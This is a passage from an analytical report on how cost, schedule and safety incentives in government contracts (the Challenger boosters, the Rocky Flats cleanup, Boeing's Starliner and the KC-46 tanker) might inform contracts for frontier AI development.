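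In the example, the target price (target cost plus target fee) is $1,080 million. With a ceiling price of $1,200 million, the point of total assumption is 1,000 + 120 ÷ 0.7, or about $1,171 million. If the work costs $1,300 million, the lab loses $100 million, whereas under the cost-plus version it would still earn its $30 million minimum fee.

When a project is already far over budget, a further $20 million evaluation therefore costs the lab nothing under the cost-plus contract, apart from any schedule deduction, but the full $20 million under the fixed-price contract.

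DFARS PGI's *Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*, which guides the Defense Department's contracting officers, suggests starting with a ceiling of 120 percent of the target cost and an even split of overruns and savings. It advises against this kind of contract when costs are too uncertain to set a realistic ceiling, as they probably are in frontier AI development.

### Setting an exchange rate between goals

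A formula that covers both cost and schedule sets an exchange rate between them. In the example, the lab loses 30 cents for each extra dollar of cost and $5 million for each month of delay, so it would spend up to $16.7 million to finish a month sooner. If a month were worth only $10 million to the customer, spending more than that would be wasteful. The right deduction would be the lab's 30% share of that value, or $3 million a month.

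The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Structuring multiple-incentive contracts* says that a contract with several incentives should compel the contractor to make trade-offs between them, consistent with the government's overall aims. The rules require a cost incentive so that the government does not reward results that cost more than they are worth. A customer worried about safety might cut the lab's share of costs to 5 percent. The evaluation would then cost the lab only $1 million through the cost share. But if the schedule deduction stayed at $5 million, the lab would be willing to spend up to $100 million to save a month, so the customer would need to reduce both incentives together.

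A formula fee can include safety by paying for each point on a safety test. If a point earned $1 million, the lab would value it as much as $3.3 million of savings or about six days of schedule. It would stop improving safety when another point cost more than that. Scoring works best when the result is easier to observe than the safety of an AI system. For example, GAO describes a missile defence contract that offered $25 million if one of the first two flight tests succeeded and charged the contractor $15 million if the missile missed.

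The customer could instead make safety a gate and pay nothing for a model until it passed an independent evaluation. The lab could not then make up for a failed evaluation by saving money or time. But it would have a strong reason to seek an easy test or dispute a bad result, and a schedule deduction that continued while the lab waited for a decision would add to that pressure every month. The customer should therefore pause the deduction during the evaluation.

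A deduction for unsafe conduct can cover problems that no test measures, such as hiding a bad result. Its effect depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. A contractor will also take it less seriously if the customer must prove fault in a dispute. Most projects would probably need a gate for the dangers they can test for and deductions for concealment, with scores used only for routine work that is easy to measure.

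### Do cost incentives control costs?

The evidence that incentive fees reduce costs is mixed. In its 2005 study of Defense Department contracts, GAO looked at 27 with incentive fees and found that 52 percent had exceeded their target price or were expected to. The Navy expected an amphibious transport ship, the LPD 17, to exceed its target of $644 million by at least 139 percent. On terms like those in the example, the cost incentive would have ended long before the overrun grew that large. Another Navy contract called for 50 kits to refurbish patrol aircraft, but the money ran out after 13.

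The 52 percent figure is weak evidence against the incentive. DFARS PGI advises officials to choose a target cost that the contractor is equally likely to beat or exceed. If they follow this advice, about half of contracts will overrun even when the incentive works well. The size of the worst overruns is more informative, because it suggests that officials could not estimate some projects' costs well enough for the formula to be useful.

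The clearest success supports this explanation. Officials saved $42 million on an early production contract for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 missile, and credited a cost model they had developed on the previous contract. A government hiring a lab to build an unprecedented AI system would have no such cost model.

Schedule incentives can also fail when the obstacle is technical. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Army offered a contractor incentive fees to destroy chemical weapons faster. The contractor missed its third milestone, and the programme fell more than a year behind. The Defense Department blamed unforeseen technical problems that it thought no contract wording could have prevented. Although the fee was set by a formula, the Army then moved the milestone back by 14 months and let the contractor try again for 80 percent of the fee.

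According to GAO, older studies by Frederic Scherer at Harvard in 1964, Irving Fisher at the RAND Corporation in 1968 and GAO itself in 1987 found that incentive fees did not consistently lead contractors to control costs. One reason was that contractors often cared more about winning future government work than about earning a higher fee on the current contract. A weak cost incentive gives a contractor less reason to skip tests, but a safety bonus of similar size might be just as weak.

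The Defense Department has been more optimistic about incentive fees. In the early 1960s its officials claimed that incentive-fee contracts cost 10 percent less than fixed-fee ones. In guidance from 2016, the department stated a preference for incentive contracts, where appropriate, because it had found a strong correlation between them and better cost and schedule results. But in the same guidance it explained that fixed-price contracts show less cost growth because officials use them for less risky work. Officials may also choose incentive contracts for more predictable work, so the correlation does not show that the incentives caused the better results.

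A contractor can also earn a higher fee by persuading the customer to accept an inflated target cost. To address this, two theses from the US Naval Postgraduate School propose a formula that bases the target fee and share ratio on the target cost the contractor chooses (Miller and Clift, 2025, *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design*; Besser, 2025, *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*). The following menu, with invented figures in millions of dollars, shows how such a formula can reward an honest estimate.

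| Target cost the lab chooses | Target fee | Lab's share | Fee if the work costs 900 | Fee if it costs 1,000 | Fee if it costs 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 115 | 40% | 115 | 75 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 30% | 110 | 80 | 50 |
| 1,100 | 55 | 20% | 95 | 75 | 55 |

The lab earns the most by choosing the cost it expects as its target. A lab that expects to spend $1,000 million would earn $80 million by choosing that target, but only $75 million by choosing either of the others. This resembles the menu of contracts in Laffont and Tirole's theory. The idea remains largely theoretical, and Miller and Clift list testing it on real defence projects as future research.

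Like Laffont and Tirole's menu, the scheme also has the drawback that a lab may expect low costs only because it plans to test less. With these figures, a later $20 million evaluation would reduce the fee by $8 million for a lab that had chosen the lowest target, but by only $4 million for one that had chosen the highest.

### The Challenger booster contract

The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed and its seven crew killed shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, when a seal failed in a joint of one of its two solid rocket motors. Morton Thiokol made the motors for NASA under a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract. GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) and the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) set out the contract's main fee terms.

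| Result | Effect on Thiokol's fee |
|---|---|
| Costs below target | Thiokol keeps 60 percent of the saving |
| Costs above target | Loss of up to 40 percent of the overrun |
| Late delivery | Loss of $100,000 to $200,000 per unit |
| All motors perform successfully | 12.5 percent more fee, earned in three blocks |
| Loss of life or of the shuttle because the motors did not meet specifications | Loss of $10 million |
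| Damaged seals without a mission failure | None |

The last row worried the committee most. By the time of the accident, hot gas had eroded or leaked past the seals more than 25 times, and Thiokol had never lost any fee for it. In July 1985 one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, clearly warned of the danger, and another, Arnold Thompson, suggested a possible short-term fix. Thompson later testified that the fix would probably have delayed deliveries by a month or two. The committee argued that managers who thought a disaster unlikely had little financial reason to accept such a delay. If they put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, for example, the $10 million deduction would have an expected cost of $10,000, a tenth of the smallest penalty for one late unit.

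The committee blamed NASA for writing a contract with no penalty for such warning signs, but it probably overstated the money at stake. It believed Thiokol was eligible for an incentive fee of about $75 million, but GAO later put the fee for work before the accident at $47.8 million, of which only $9.3 million came from incentives. Thiokol earned $6.9 million of the incentive money for a projected cost saving and $2.4 million for the successful flights of the first seven sets of motors. Part of the saving was doubtful, because NASA's contracting officer concluded that Thiokol had overstated its original costs by about $2.2 million.

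GAO's account also weakens the idea that the formula discouraged Thiokol from fixing the joint. Before the accident, NASA was reimbursing the company for redesigning the joint and paying it a fee for the work. The formula may still have made both sides slower to interrupt deliveries, but neither investigation shows that it did.

On the night before the launch, the fee formula gave Thiokol more reason to delay than to launch. NASA had already accepted the motors, so the company no longer faced a late-delivery penalty on them, but a disaster could cost it $10 million and a performance bonus. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* reports that Thiokol's managers still recommended launching, over the objections of 15 of their own engineers. At the time, the company was negotiating its next production contract and faced competition for work it had held exclusively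 since 1973. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that Thiokol's managers had discounted sound technical concerns because of how NASA managers first reacted to them. Pressure from NASA, and perhaps the hope of future business, seems to have influenced Thiokol's managers more than the fee did.

After the accident, NASA found the $10 million deduction difficult to enforce because it would have had to show that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications. Thiokol could have replied that the temperature requirements were ambiguous, that NASA had accepted the design, or that NASA had used its position in the contract talks to obtain the recommendation to launch. In a settlement, Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee, and NASA agreed not to formally conclude that the company was responsible. NASA also reimbursed Thiokol for about $505 million of redesign and recovery work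 but paid no fee on it. Because the contract had grown, the maximum fee still rose from $84.4 million to $86 million.

The committee found a similar imbalance in a Lockheed company's contract to prepare shuttles for launch. The incentive fee, which depended mainly on cost but also on safe launches and landings, could reach 14 percent of the contract's value. The award fee, which covered the contractor's wider safety record, could reach only 1 percent. Staff often worked many days in a row, and fatigue contributed to a dangerous error on the mission before Challenger's last. But NASA had also failed to supply enough spare parts, which added to the overtime, so the fee was at most one cause.

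NASA managers defended the small award fee by saying that contractors cared about their ratings, which affected their chances of winning more work. A vice-president of McDonnell Douglas, another shuttle contractor, told the committee that he had never seen a contractor deliberately compromise safety for profit, although he thought larger safety incentives might do some good. After the accident, NASA moved Thiokol's remaining work to a base fee plus an award fee. Half of the award depended on the quality and timeliness of specific events, such as design reviews and deliveries, and the other half on broader performance, including quality assurance and cost control. NASA's contracting officer said the change would let the agency shift its emphasis as new problems appeared, which the old formula had not allowed.

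## What happened at Rocky Flats when speed was rewarded?

After the Challenger accident, NASA replaced Thiokol's formula fee with an award fee. The Department of Energy made the opposite change at Rocky Flats, where it had paid award fees to Rockwell and EG&G despite serious safety problems. In 1995 the department hired Kaiser-Hill to clean up the site for a fee that depended mostly on finishing specified tasks. A second contract, in 2000, rewarded Kaiser-Hill for finishing the whole cleanup cheaply and early. The company finished more than a year ahead of schedule, and its workers got hurt far less often by the end than at the start.

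### Paying for tasks

Under the 1995 contract, 15 percent of the fee was fixed and 85 percent depended on "performance measures", each of which attached a sum of money to a task. Kaiser-Hill had promised its employees a fifth of its profits, so its managers took the measures seriously. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006), a frank history by its site office, describes some of the results. When officials offered a fee for recycling cafeteria waste, Kaiser-Hill assigned people to watch the bins. When officials offered a fee for removing some old trailers, the company moved them to a storage lot next to the site, although officials had wanted them sold.

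The customer also had trouble setting sensible targets. In one three-month period, Kaiser-Hill vented 1,204 storage drums containing potentially explosive gases and earned $339,774 for "superior" performance. In the next three months, it vented about 600 drums and earned $666,353, because the new target counted 600 as acceptable. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Contractor Incentive Programs* (1997) found that officials had no objective data to support either target.

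Annual targets created further problems, which Dan and Sandlin describe in *The Rocky Flats Closure Contract* (2001). Dan managed contracts for the department's site office, and Sandlin managed them for Kaiser-Hill. Negotiating fees every year took managers' attention away from the project, and the yearly deadlines encouraged work that earned money soon over work that the whole cleanup needed. Officials cut the number of measures from more than 60 to fewer than 15 and began paying extra for work brought forward from later years, but they still had to decide each year what to reward.

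The measures of safety performance worked worst. They rewarded low quarterly counts of injuries, reported incidents and breaches of the limits that prevent accidental chain reactions. According to the Department of Energy, contractors responded by not reporting some events, relabelling others and leaving out subcontractors' failures. The figures improved with hardly any improvement in actual safety.

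Officials sometimes paid for safety improvements that the figures did not support. Kaiser-Hill received $60,920 for reducing safety violations in a building that had had none the quarter before. It also received $584,240 for finding its own violations, although officials had found three themselves and the contract allowed only two. The department eventually stopped paying for good safety figures and deducted money for failures instead. A customer that paid an AI developer for each completed safety evaluation could expect similar problems.

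### The closure contract

The 2000 contract replaced the annual targets with one goal, "physical completion", which it defined by seven conditions. They included demolishing the buildings, removing the waste and ensuring that water leaving the site met Colorado's standards.

Kaiser-Hill would earn a target fee of $340 million if the work cost between $3.963 billion (the target cost) and $4.163 billion. The fee would rise by 30 cents for each dollar below that range and fall by 30 cents for each dollar above it, but could not exceed $460 million or drop below $150 million. A separate schedule incentive would add $15 million for finishing on the target date of 15 December 2006, or $20 million for finishing by the end of March 2006. Kaiser-Hill would lose $20 million if it took until the end of March 2008.

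Like the schedule incentive, the cost share rewarded speed, because the site cost money every day it stayed open. The two sides had planned on funding of $657 million a year. If all work had stopped for a month while spending continued at that rate, Kaiser-Hill's share of the extra cost would have been about $16 million, unless the fee had already reached one of its limits or costs were in the neutral range. Kaiser-Hill would have lost at most about $4 million under the schedule formula for the same month. Removing the schedule bonus from a contract like this would therefore leave most of the pressure to hurry in place.

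The department withheld much of the fee until the end. At target performance, Kaiser-Hill received about $6 million a quarter, roughly half of what it was earning. It would receive much of the rest after meeting the first four conditions, which covered the most difficult and hazardous work, so it had a reason to deal with the worst dangers first.

The contract set three classes of deduction for safety, environmental and security failures:

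| Class | Kind of failure | Maximum deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious, such as a death at work caused by the contractor | Six months' fee |
| 2 | Conditions significantly adverse to safety | $2 million |
| 3 | Signs that the contractor was not focused on improving safety | $250,000 |

At the target rate, six months' fee was about $25 million. Unlike cost overruns, these failures could push the total fee below the $150 million minimum, so a contractor already far over budget could still lose more of its fee. The smaller deductions were weak compared with the cost incentive. Kaiser-Hill would earn enough in fee from saving about $830,000 to cover the largest class 3 deduction.

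The Department of Energy gave Kaiser-Hill generous terms. It negotiated only with that company because it thought a competition would disrupt the work. A government cost estimate had recommended a target fee of no more than 5 percent of cost, but the negotiators agreed to about 9 percent, a difference of $157 million. They had also started from a minimum fee of zero. *Issues Regarding Fee Structure for Three Environmental Management Contracts* (2001), by the department's Office of Inspector General, found no adequate record of why they conceded so much. The department replied that the fee reflected the risks. Kaiser-Hill had, for example, given up the right to ask for more money if it found contamination in unexpected places.

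### An early finish

GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup* (February 2001) judged that Kaiser-Hill was unlikely to finish by the end of 2006. The company declared the work complete on 13 October 2005, about 14 months early, and the department agreed in December. The project cost about $530 million less than the contract budget. Kaiser-Hill earned about $510 million in fee and gave roughly $100 million of it to its workers, according to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006). The department added $30 million for incentive pay.

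The rewards reached most of the workforce. Steelworkers' bonuses and building workers' raises depended on schedule. Managers rated salaried employees on both project and safety performance, but the value of those employees' incentive pay depended on the project's final cost.

Some time-saving ideas also made the work safer. The site had 1,475 gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff had handled plutonium. Workers had been cutting them up by hand in cumbersome protective suits. Kaiser-Hill found that wiping the gloveboxes with a cerium nitrate solution removed enough contamination to ship many of them whole. It also demolished one large building with explosives, which saved about four months and kept workers away from heavy machinery and falling debris. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, speed and safety were complements here, so rewarding one could increase both.

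By early 2003, Kaiser-Hill was on course to earn the maximum fee and, according to GAO, was no longer working aggressively to save more time or money. The department responded by raising the maximum by $100 million. In return, the company gave up its claims to higher target fees for 14 contract changes. It eventually earned $49 million of the extra money by saving another $129 million.

The change made sense for a customer that wanted the site closed, but it also meant that every extra dollar spent on safety once again reduced Kaiser-Hill's fee. A customer buying AI development might prefer to keep the maximum fee low and promise not to raise it.

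### The safety record

Within the first year of the closure contract, the department was worried about the number and severity of safety violations. In January 2001 it ordered Kaiser-Hill to improve, because it believed the company was focusing too much on accelerating the schedule. This is what the two-task model predicts when a customer increases the reward for speed.

Kaiser-Hill then involved senior managers more closely, brought workers into safety planning and built a mock workplace where they could practise with tools and ladders. By the end of 2004 the injury rate had fallen to 0.9 a year per 100 full-time workers, from 7.6 when the company arrived in July 1995. The contract's limit was 3.5, and the average in the construction industry was 6.4. The rate of injuries that led to lost working days fell from 4.6 to 0.2. No worker died or was seriously injured during the closure project.

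It is hard to say how much of this was due to the closure contract, because the comparison starts almost five years before the contract did. The deductions totaled $610,000, about 0.1 percent of the fee, so they probably account for little of it directly, although the threat of a larger deduction may have had some effect.

The threat of a shutdown was probably a stronger incentive than the fee deductions. The Department of Energy could stop unsafe work without the contractor's agreement, and it concluded that a stoppage would probably cost Kaiser-Hill more than the deduction for the incident that caused it. Staff summed up the arrangement as "If we don't work safely, we don't work." By the contract's figures, a week-long shutdown of the whole site at normal spending would have cost the company nearly $4 million in fee, about twice the largest class 2 deduction. Most stoppages affected only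 part of the site and so cost less, but managers still had a financial reason to prevent accidents.

This incentive did not always make people stop when they should have. In May 2003 a fire broke out in a glovebox about 20 feet tall, where workers had failed to remove used rags. The department blamed complacency and negligence among an experienced crew. Later reviews found that Kaiser-Hill had resumed dismantling work before it properly understood what caused the fire. DuPont had made a similar mistake at Savannah River in 1988 while working for a fee of one dollar, so the urge to keep working does not depend on a large fee.

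### Other reasons for the success

GAO warned against giving the fee too much credit. Congress and the department gave Rocky Flats steady funding every year, which few large government projects can count on. Other federal sites took its waste. The dry climate also helped by limiting erosion, and thick layers of shale and claystone protected the deep drinking-water supply. The main contaminants, plutonium and americium, tend to stick to soil, so workers could dig them up.

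The regulators were also unusually cooperative. Colorado officials had 14 or 30 days to review most documents but sometimes approved them the same day. They described the pace as "frantic" and said that Kaiser-Hill could not have finished so early if the state had taken the full review time.

Much of the saving came before the 2000 closure contract. In March 1995 the department expected the cleanup to take about 65 years and cost more than $37 billion. By August 1997 it was planning to finish in 2006 for about $7 billion. The 1995 contract's incentives may have contributed to that change, but so did a new cleanup agreement with the regulators and a much more ambitious plan. The 2000 contract's fee can explain only the improvement on that plan. Kaiser-Hill had written the project plan on which the two sides based the target cost, so the target may have been easier to beat than it looked. However,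 GAO's pessimism in 2001 suggests that outsiders didn't think so.

### What the injury rate missed

Injury counts are useful for tracking falls and cuts but of little use for slower harm. In 2000, for example, the site discovered that several workers in one plutonium building had been taking in small amounts of plutonium. Some of the releases were too small to set off the air alarms. Kaiser-Hill then required respirators for most jobs where such releases were likely.

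Injury counts also don't show whether the contractor cleaned the land properly. Regulators relied on Kaiser-Hill's soil data to approve 360 areas of known or suspected contamination. The department was supposed to independently assess the controls on that data but never did, and an official could not explain why. It had also asked the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which is part of the department, to review the contractor's scans for remaining radiation. In November 2005, a month after Kaiser-Hill declared the job finished, the department cancelled part of that review. Officials said the work would add too little information to justify finishing it, but they had not documented the decision.

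The cleanup was probably sound. GAO found Kaiser-Hill's data controls robust, Colorado took its own water samples, and a federal health agency concluded that the site posed no apparent hazard to its neighbours. But the department had accepted important data from a company that earned more by finishing sooner, without the planned checks. An AI customer that did the same might have no state regulator to check the data independently, and so would have less protection.

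### Later closure contracts

About six months after the Rocky Flats deal, the department negotiated another closure contract for Fernald, a former uranium plant in Ohio. That contract required a document setting out how the department and the contractor would confirm that the work was complete, which officials at Rocky Flats had to improvise near the end.

In 2005, the Department of Energy's *River Corridor Closure Contract*, for part of the Hanford site, kept the basic formula but changed the balance of incentives.

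| Term | Rocky Flats, 2000 | Hanford River Corridor, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Target cost | $3.963 billion | $1.794 billion |
| Target fee | $340 million | $125.6 million |
| Contractor's share of savings and overruns | 30% | 20% |
| Range of cost fee | $150 million to $460 million | Zero to $242.2 million |
| Schedule incentive | $20 million loss to $20 million gain | Zero to $40 million gain |

With the lower share, each dollar of safety work cost the contractor less. But the contractor still had a strong reason to hurry. The largest schedule bonus was almost a third of the target fee, compared with about 6 percent at Rocky Flats, and finishing in March 2012 instead of six months later was worth an extra $10 million.

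The River Corridor contract also let the department cut the fee if recordable injuries averaged more than 1.9 per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people) for two quarters in a row. This limit was much stricter than the one at Rocky Flats and could encourage safer work, but it also gave the contractor a reason to avoid recording injuries, the problem that had spoiled the 1995 measures. The contract partly addressed this by also allowing a deduction for failing to report accurate compliance data.

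### Why the lesson transfers poorly to AI

At Rocky Flats, working faster had a safety benefit. The plutonium endangered workers and the people of Denver until Kaiser-Hill removed it, so finishing a year early ended that danger a year sooner. By contrast, finishing a more capable AI model may create a new danger, and early delivery gives everyone less time to prepare safeguards. Staying ahead of a less careful developer could still justify speed, but the customer would need evidence that such a race existed.

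Stopping work also plays a different role in AI development. Kaiser-Hill could protect its fee by working safely, because accidents led to shutdowns. For an AI lab, the pause may itself be the safety measure, and the lab may need to act on a warning before any accident happens. Under the Rocky Flats formula, it would pay 30 percent of the cost of keeping its staff and computers idle. A lab that ignored the warning would pay nothing unless someone found out. If its engineers also received bonuses for meeting the schedule, as the steelworkers did, they would have a personal reason not to call for a halt.

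It was also much easier to check whether the work was complete at Rocky Flats. Anyone could see whether a building was gone, and laboratories could measure plutonium in soil. There is not yet a comparable way to confirm that an advanced model is safe.

Some AI work resembles a cleanup, such as fixing known security flaws or moving dangerous models into better-protected data centres. A customer could reasonably reward a lab for finishing that work early, provided the customer defined the result carefully enough to avoid paying for work that technically qualified but left the problem in place.

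## Do fixed-price contracts lead developers to cut testing?

At Rocky Flats, Kaiser-Hill paid 30 cents of each extra dollar it spent. A contractor on fixed-price milestones pays the full cost of every additional test, and the test may also delay its next milestone payment.

Suppose a lab is about to deliver a model to a customer who will pay $200 million for it. The lab's staff propose one more evaluation, which would cost $20 million and take three months. If the lab borrows at 8 percent a year, waiting three months for the payment costs another $4 million. The staff think there is a one in 20 chance that the evaluation will reveal a serious fault. If repairing that fault after delivery would cost the lab $400 million, the evaluation saves $20 million on average. That is less than its total cost of $24 million, so a lab that cared only about money would skip it. If the repair would cost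 $600 million, the expected saving rises to $30 million and the lab would test.

A fixed price can encourage testing, because the contractor pays for its own failures. Under cost reimbursement, the customer would normally pay for both the evaluation and the repair. A firm with other customers also has a reason to test, since it could lose their business after a public failure.

But the lab counts only its own losses. If the fault could do $10 billion of damage to the public, the evaluation would be worth $500 million on average to everyone else, but the lab would make the same decision unless it were liable for the damage. Hart and colleagues' model of private prisons has the same gap between what the contractor saves and what others lose.

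### Two capsules, one programme

NASA's Commercial Crew Program offers an unusually good comparison because two companies did the same job under the same kind of contract. In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX at fixed prices to develop capsules that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies own the capsules, and NASA buys flights. The prices and flight records below come mainly from *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 report by the agency's inspector general. The seat prices are the inspector general's 2019 estimates, as GeekWire reported them.

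| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed price | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Estimated price per seat | $90 million | $55 million |
| Escape test during a launch | No | Yes, in January 2020 |
| First flight with a crew | June 2024 | May 2020 |
| NASA certification to carry crews | 2027 at the earliest | 2020 |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | 1 | 12 |

Both companies began carrying crews later than 2017, the date NASA had hoped for. NASA let each company decide how to prove that its capsule could escape from a failing rocket. SpaceX launched an empty capsule and made it escape in mid-flight, while Boeing relied on an escape test from the ground and on computer analysis. In April 2019, one of SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsules exploded on a test stand just before its escape engines were due to fire. The explosion destroyed the capsule and delayed the programme,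 but it exposed a dangerous fault before anyone flew.

Boeing discovered some serious software faults in its Starliner capsule only after launch. On an uncrewed flight in December 2019, the capsule's clock was 11 hours wrong, so it fired its thrusters at the wrong time, used too much fuel and could not reach the International Space Station. While it was still in orbit, engineers found and corrected a second software error that could have made the capsule collide with its service module after the two separated. Boeing had tested the software in segments. A continuous simulation from launch to docking would have taken just over a day and would probably have revealed the clock error. Boeing's programme manager denied that cost was the reason for testing in segments.

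Boeing then set aside $410 million, mainly to repeat the flight. It had a strong financial reason to run the longer simulation but didn't. A penalty for failure encourages testing only if managers think failure is reasonably likely, and Boeing's managers apparently did not. The $10 million penalty that Morton Thiokol faced before the Challenger accident had the same weakness.

NASA responded with more software audits, a review of the test environments and a plan to place its own staff with Boeing's software team. These measures did not prevent the next failure, which was in the thrusters. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the investigation report that NASA released in February 2026. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed the temperatures at which engineers had shown they worked. Thrusters then failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights.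 Those investigating the failures often stopped before finding the underlying cause, and NASA agreed to fly a crew without resolving the heat problem.

In June 2024 five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station with two astronauts aboard, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them and docked. NASA later sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon 286 days after launch, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). Another thruster failed during the capsule's return, leaving one backup. If that backup had also failed with people aboard, they would have died.

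The thrusters could be tested realistically on the ground. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, reports that heat vaporised some of the propellant and made valve seals swell, which restricted the flow. Boeing has since tested a new design on the ground and found that the thrusters ran about 100 degrees Fahrenheit cooler. It also plans to redesign the valve part that carries the seals.

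### What NASA could see

The investigation blamed NASA as well as Boeing. The root causes it identified were Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, NASA's "hands-off approach" at the start, and NASA managers wanting two successful providers so much that they accepted greater risk. According to report excerpts published by SpaceQ, Boeing had also relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, which left gaps in the evidence that its hardware would work.

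Under the hands-off approach, NASA's agreement with Boeing barred NASA's teams from giving feedback in key design phases, or from insisting that Boeing resolve it, according to a passage quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, concluded that the agency had lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently.

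A customer can fix the price and still demand every test result. NASA had some right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, but NASA OIG found that the agency did not use this right and so never fully analysed the simulator's failures. Officials trusted Boeing because of its long experience in space. A government that hired a well-known frontier lab might easily make the same mistake.

Optimistic schedules made the problem worse. For 41 of the 60 months before its crewed flight, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date. A team that expects to launch within months will probably find it hard to begin a long test, whoever pays for it. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that the inspector general partly blamed the capsule's poor performance on pressure to keep to an unrealistic schedule. During the 2024 mission, some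 staff felt that they had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe.

The price was also less fixed than it looked. In a 2019 audit, NASA OIG found that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices for four missions, partly to keep Boeing in the programme. The auditors thought this unnecessary. Isaacman said the 2024 flight's problems had cost about $200 million, and ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (September 2026) reported that NASA was putting more money and support behind the capsule. Boeing has still borne most of the extra cost, more than $2 billion. But a contractor that expects some help after a failure has less reason to pay for tests that might prevent one, and a government that depended on one of a few frontier labs would find it hard to refuse to help.

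### A tanker and reactor parts

In 2011 the US Air Force hired Boeing to turn a passenger jet into a refuelling tanker, the KC-46. The contract capped the government's development payments at $4.9 billion, and Boeing has since disclosed more than $7 billion in losses on the programme.

Despite these losses, the tanker did not work properly when the Air Force began accepting it in January 2019. Operators guide the refuelling boom by watching a screen, and in some light the cameras gave such a poor picture that the boom could scrape the other aircraft. The Air Force accepted the tankers anyway but withheld up to $28 million for each, and Boeing agreed to redesign the camera system at its own expense. These terms protected taxpayers well, but aircrews flew for years with a known fault because the Air Force needed tankers and the repair was slow.

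The Atomic Energy Commission had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In one case Ramey described, it ordered pipe for a large reactor at a fixed price after asking manufacturers whether they could make it, but their usual process proved inadequate and needed more research. In another, a supplier could not deliver acceptable parts for a particle accelerator, even though the commission had already paid for a study of whether anyone could build them. The commission had to renegotiate both contracts, which Ramey thought would have been easier if it had been reimbursing costs. He concluded that the worst problems with fixed prices came from "first-of-their-kind" components.

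Fixed-price contracts worked very well for submarine reactor cores. Competing manufacturers cut the price to about a third of what the commission had paid for the first cores. Ramey attributed the drop partly to the contracts and partly to experience and larger orders. The cores also came to last at least three times as long. By then the manufacturers had made many cores, and the navy could specify what it wanted.

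A new frontier model is much more like the reactor pipe than the later submarine cores. If an evaluation showed that a model needed months of unplanned safety work, a lab with a fixed-price contract would have to pay for the work or ask to change the contract. The two sides would then be arguing about money when they most needed to agree on how dangerous the model was. A fixed price would suit routine work better, such as repeating an established test on each new version of a model.

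### The contract or the company?

Zimmerman, a space historian who favours commercial contracts, blames Boeing for Starliner's failures. He argues that SpaceX had the same freedom and its capsule works, so NASA should stop buying from bad companies and let good ones do the work. The comparison does show that a fixed price doesn't make poor testing inevitable, since SpaceX succeeded at a price almost 40 percent lower than Boeing's.

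The comparison doesn't show that the contract was harmless, because the two companies had different reasons to test. SpaceX also sells Crew Dragon flights to private customers, including two that Isaacman flew on before he joined NASA, so a fatal accident would have hurt that business too. It had already flown a cargo version of Dragon to the station, so it started with a tested design. A contract that gives companies more freedom and makes them pay for each test may also let careless ones do more damage.

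Boeing's work on the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, offers another comparison because NASA reimbursed Boeing's costs. That work also ran late and over budget, and NASA OIG found that the agency had still paid $323 million, or 90 percent of the available award and incentive fees. Boeing therefore had management problems under both types of contract, but its testing of the rocket was more thorough. NASA considered skipping a ground firing of the rocket's core stage to save time, but decided to keep it. In January 2021 engineers fired the stage, intending to run the engines for as long as they would run in a launch. The engines shut down after about a minute, so the team repeated the whole test two months later.

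Boeing ran a full-length test when NASA paid for it, but tested in segments when it had to pay for the testing itself. This suggests that the contract type mattered, but NASA also had much more control over the rocket than over Starliner, which may explain the difference better than who paid.

NASA's newer Moon landers suggest that weak oversight extends beyond Boeing. SpaceX and Blue Origin will each own the lander they are developing and sell landings to NASA as a service. By March 2026, SpaceX's contract had grown by 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*. Auditors credited NASA's purchasing approach with controlling costs but found gaps in its oversight of crew safety.

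Differences between Boeing and SpaceX probably explain most of the gap between Starliner's and Crew Dragon's results. But the contract gave Boeing control over testing and NASA little part in the early design, which helps explain why Boeing's weaknesses went uncorrected for so long. In 2014 most people would have considered Boeing the safer choice, and a government choosing an AI lab similarly cannot be sure in advance whether the company has such weaknesses.

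### Paying for the test itself

A NASA payment also helps explain SpaceX's mid-flight escape test. In 2012, two years before the main contracts, SpaceX signed a development agreement with NASA that listed the test as a milestone worth $30 million. The payment may not have covered the full cost of the test, which destroyed a rocket, but it offset some of it.

A customer can do the same with an AI evaluation. In the example at the start of this section, the lab skipped an evaluation that would cost it $24 million because the expected saving was only $20 million. If the customer paid $25 million for the evaluation as a separate milestone, the lab would gain by running it even if its managers were sure the model was safe. This matters because overconfidence made the penalty for failure so ineffective at Boeing. The customer would have to pay for a properly run evaluation whatever it found, or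 the lab would have a reason to design a test that its model could pass.

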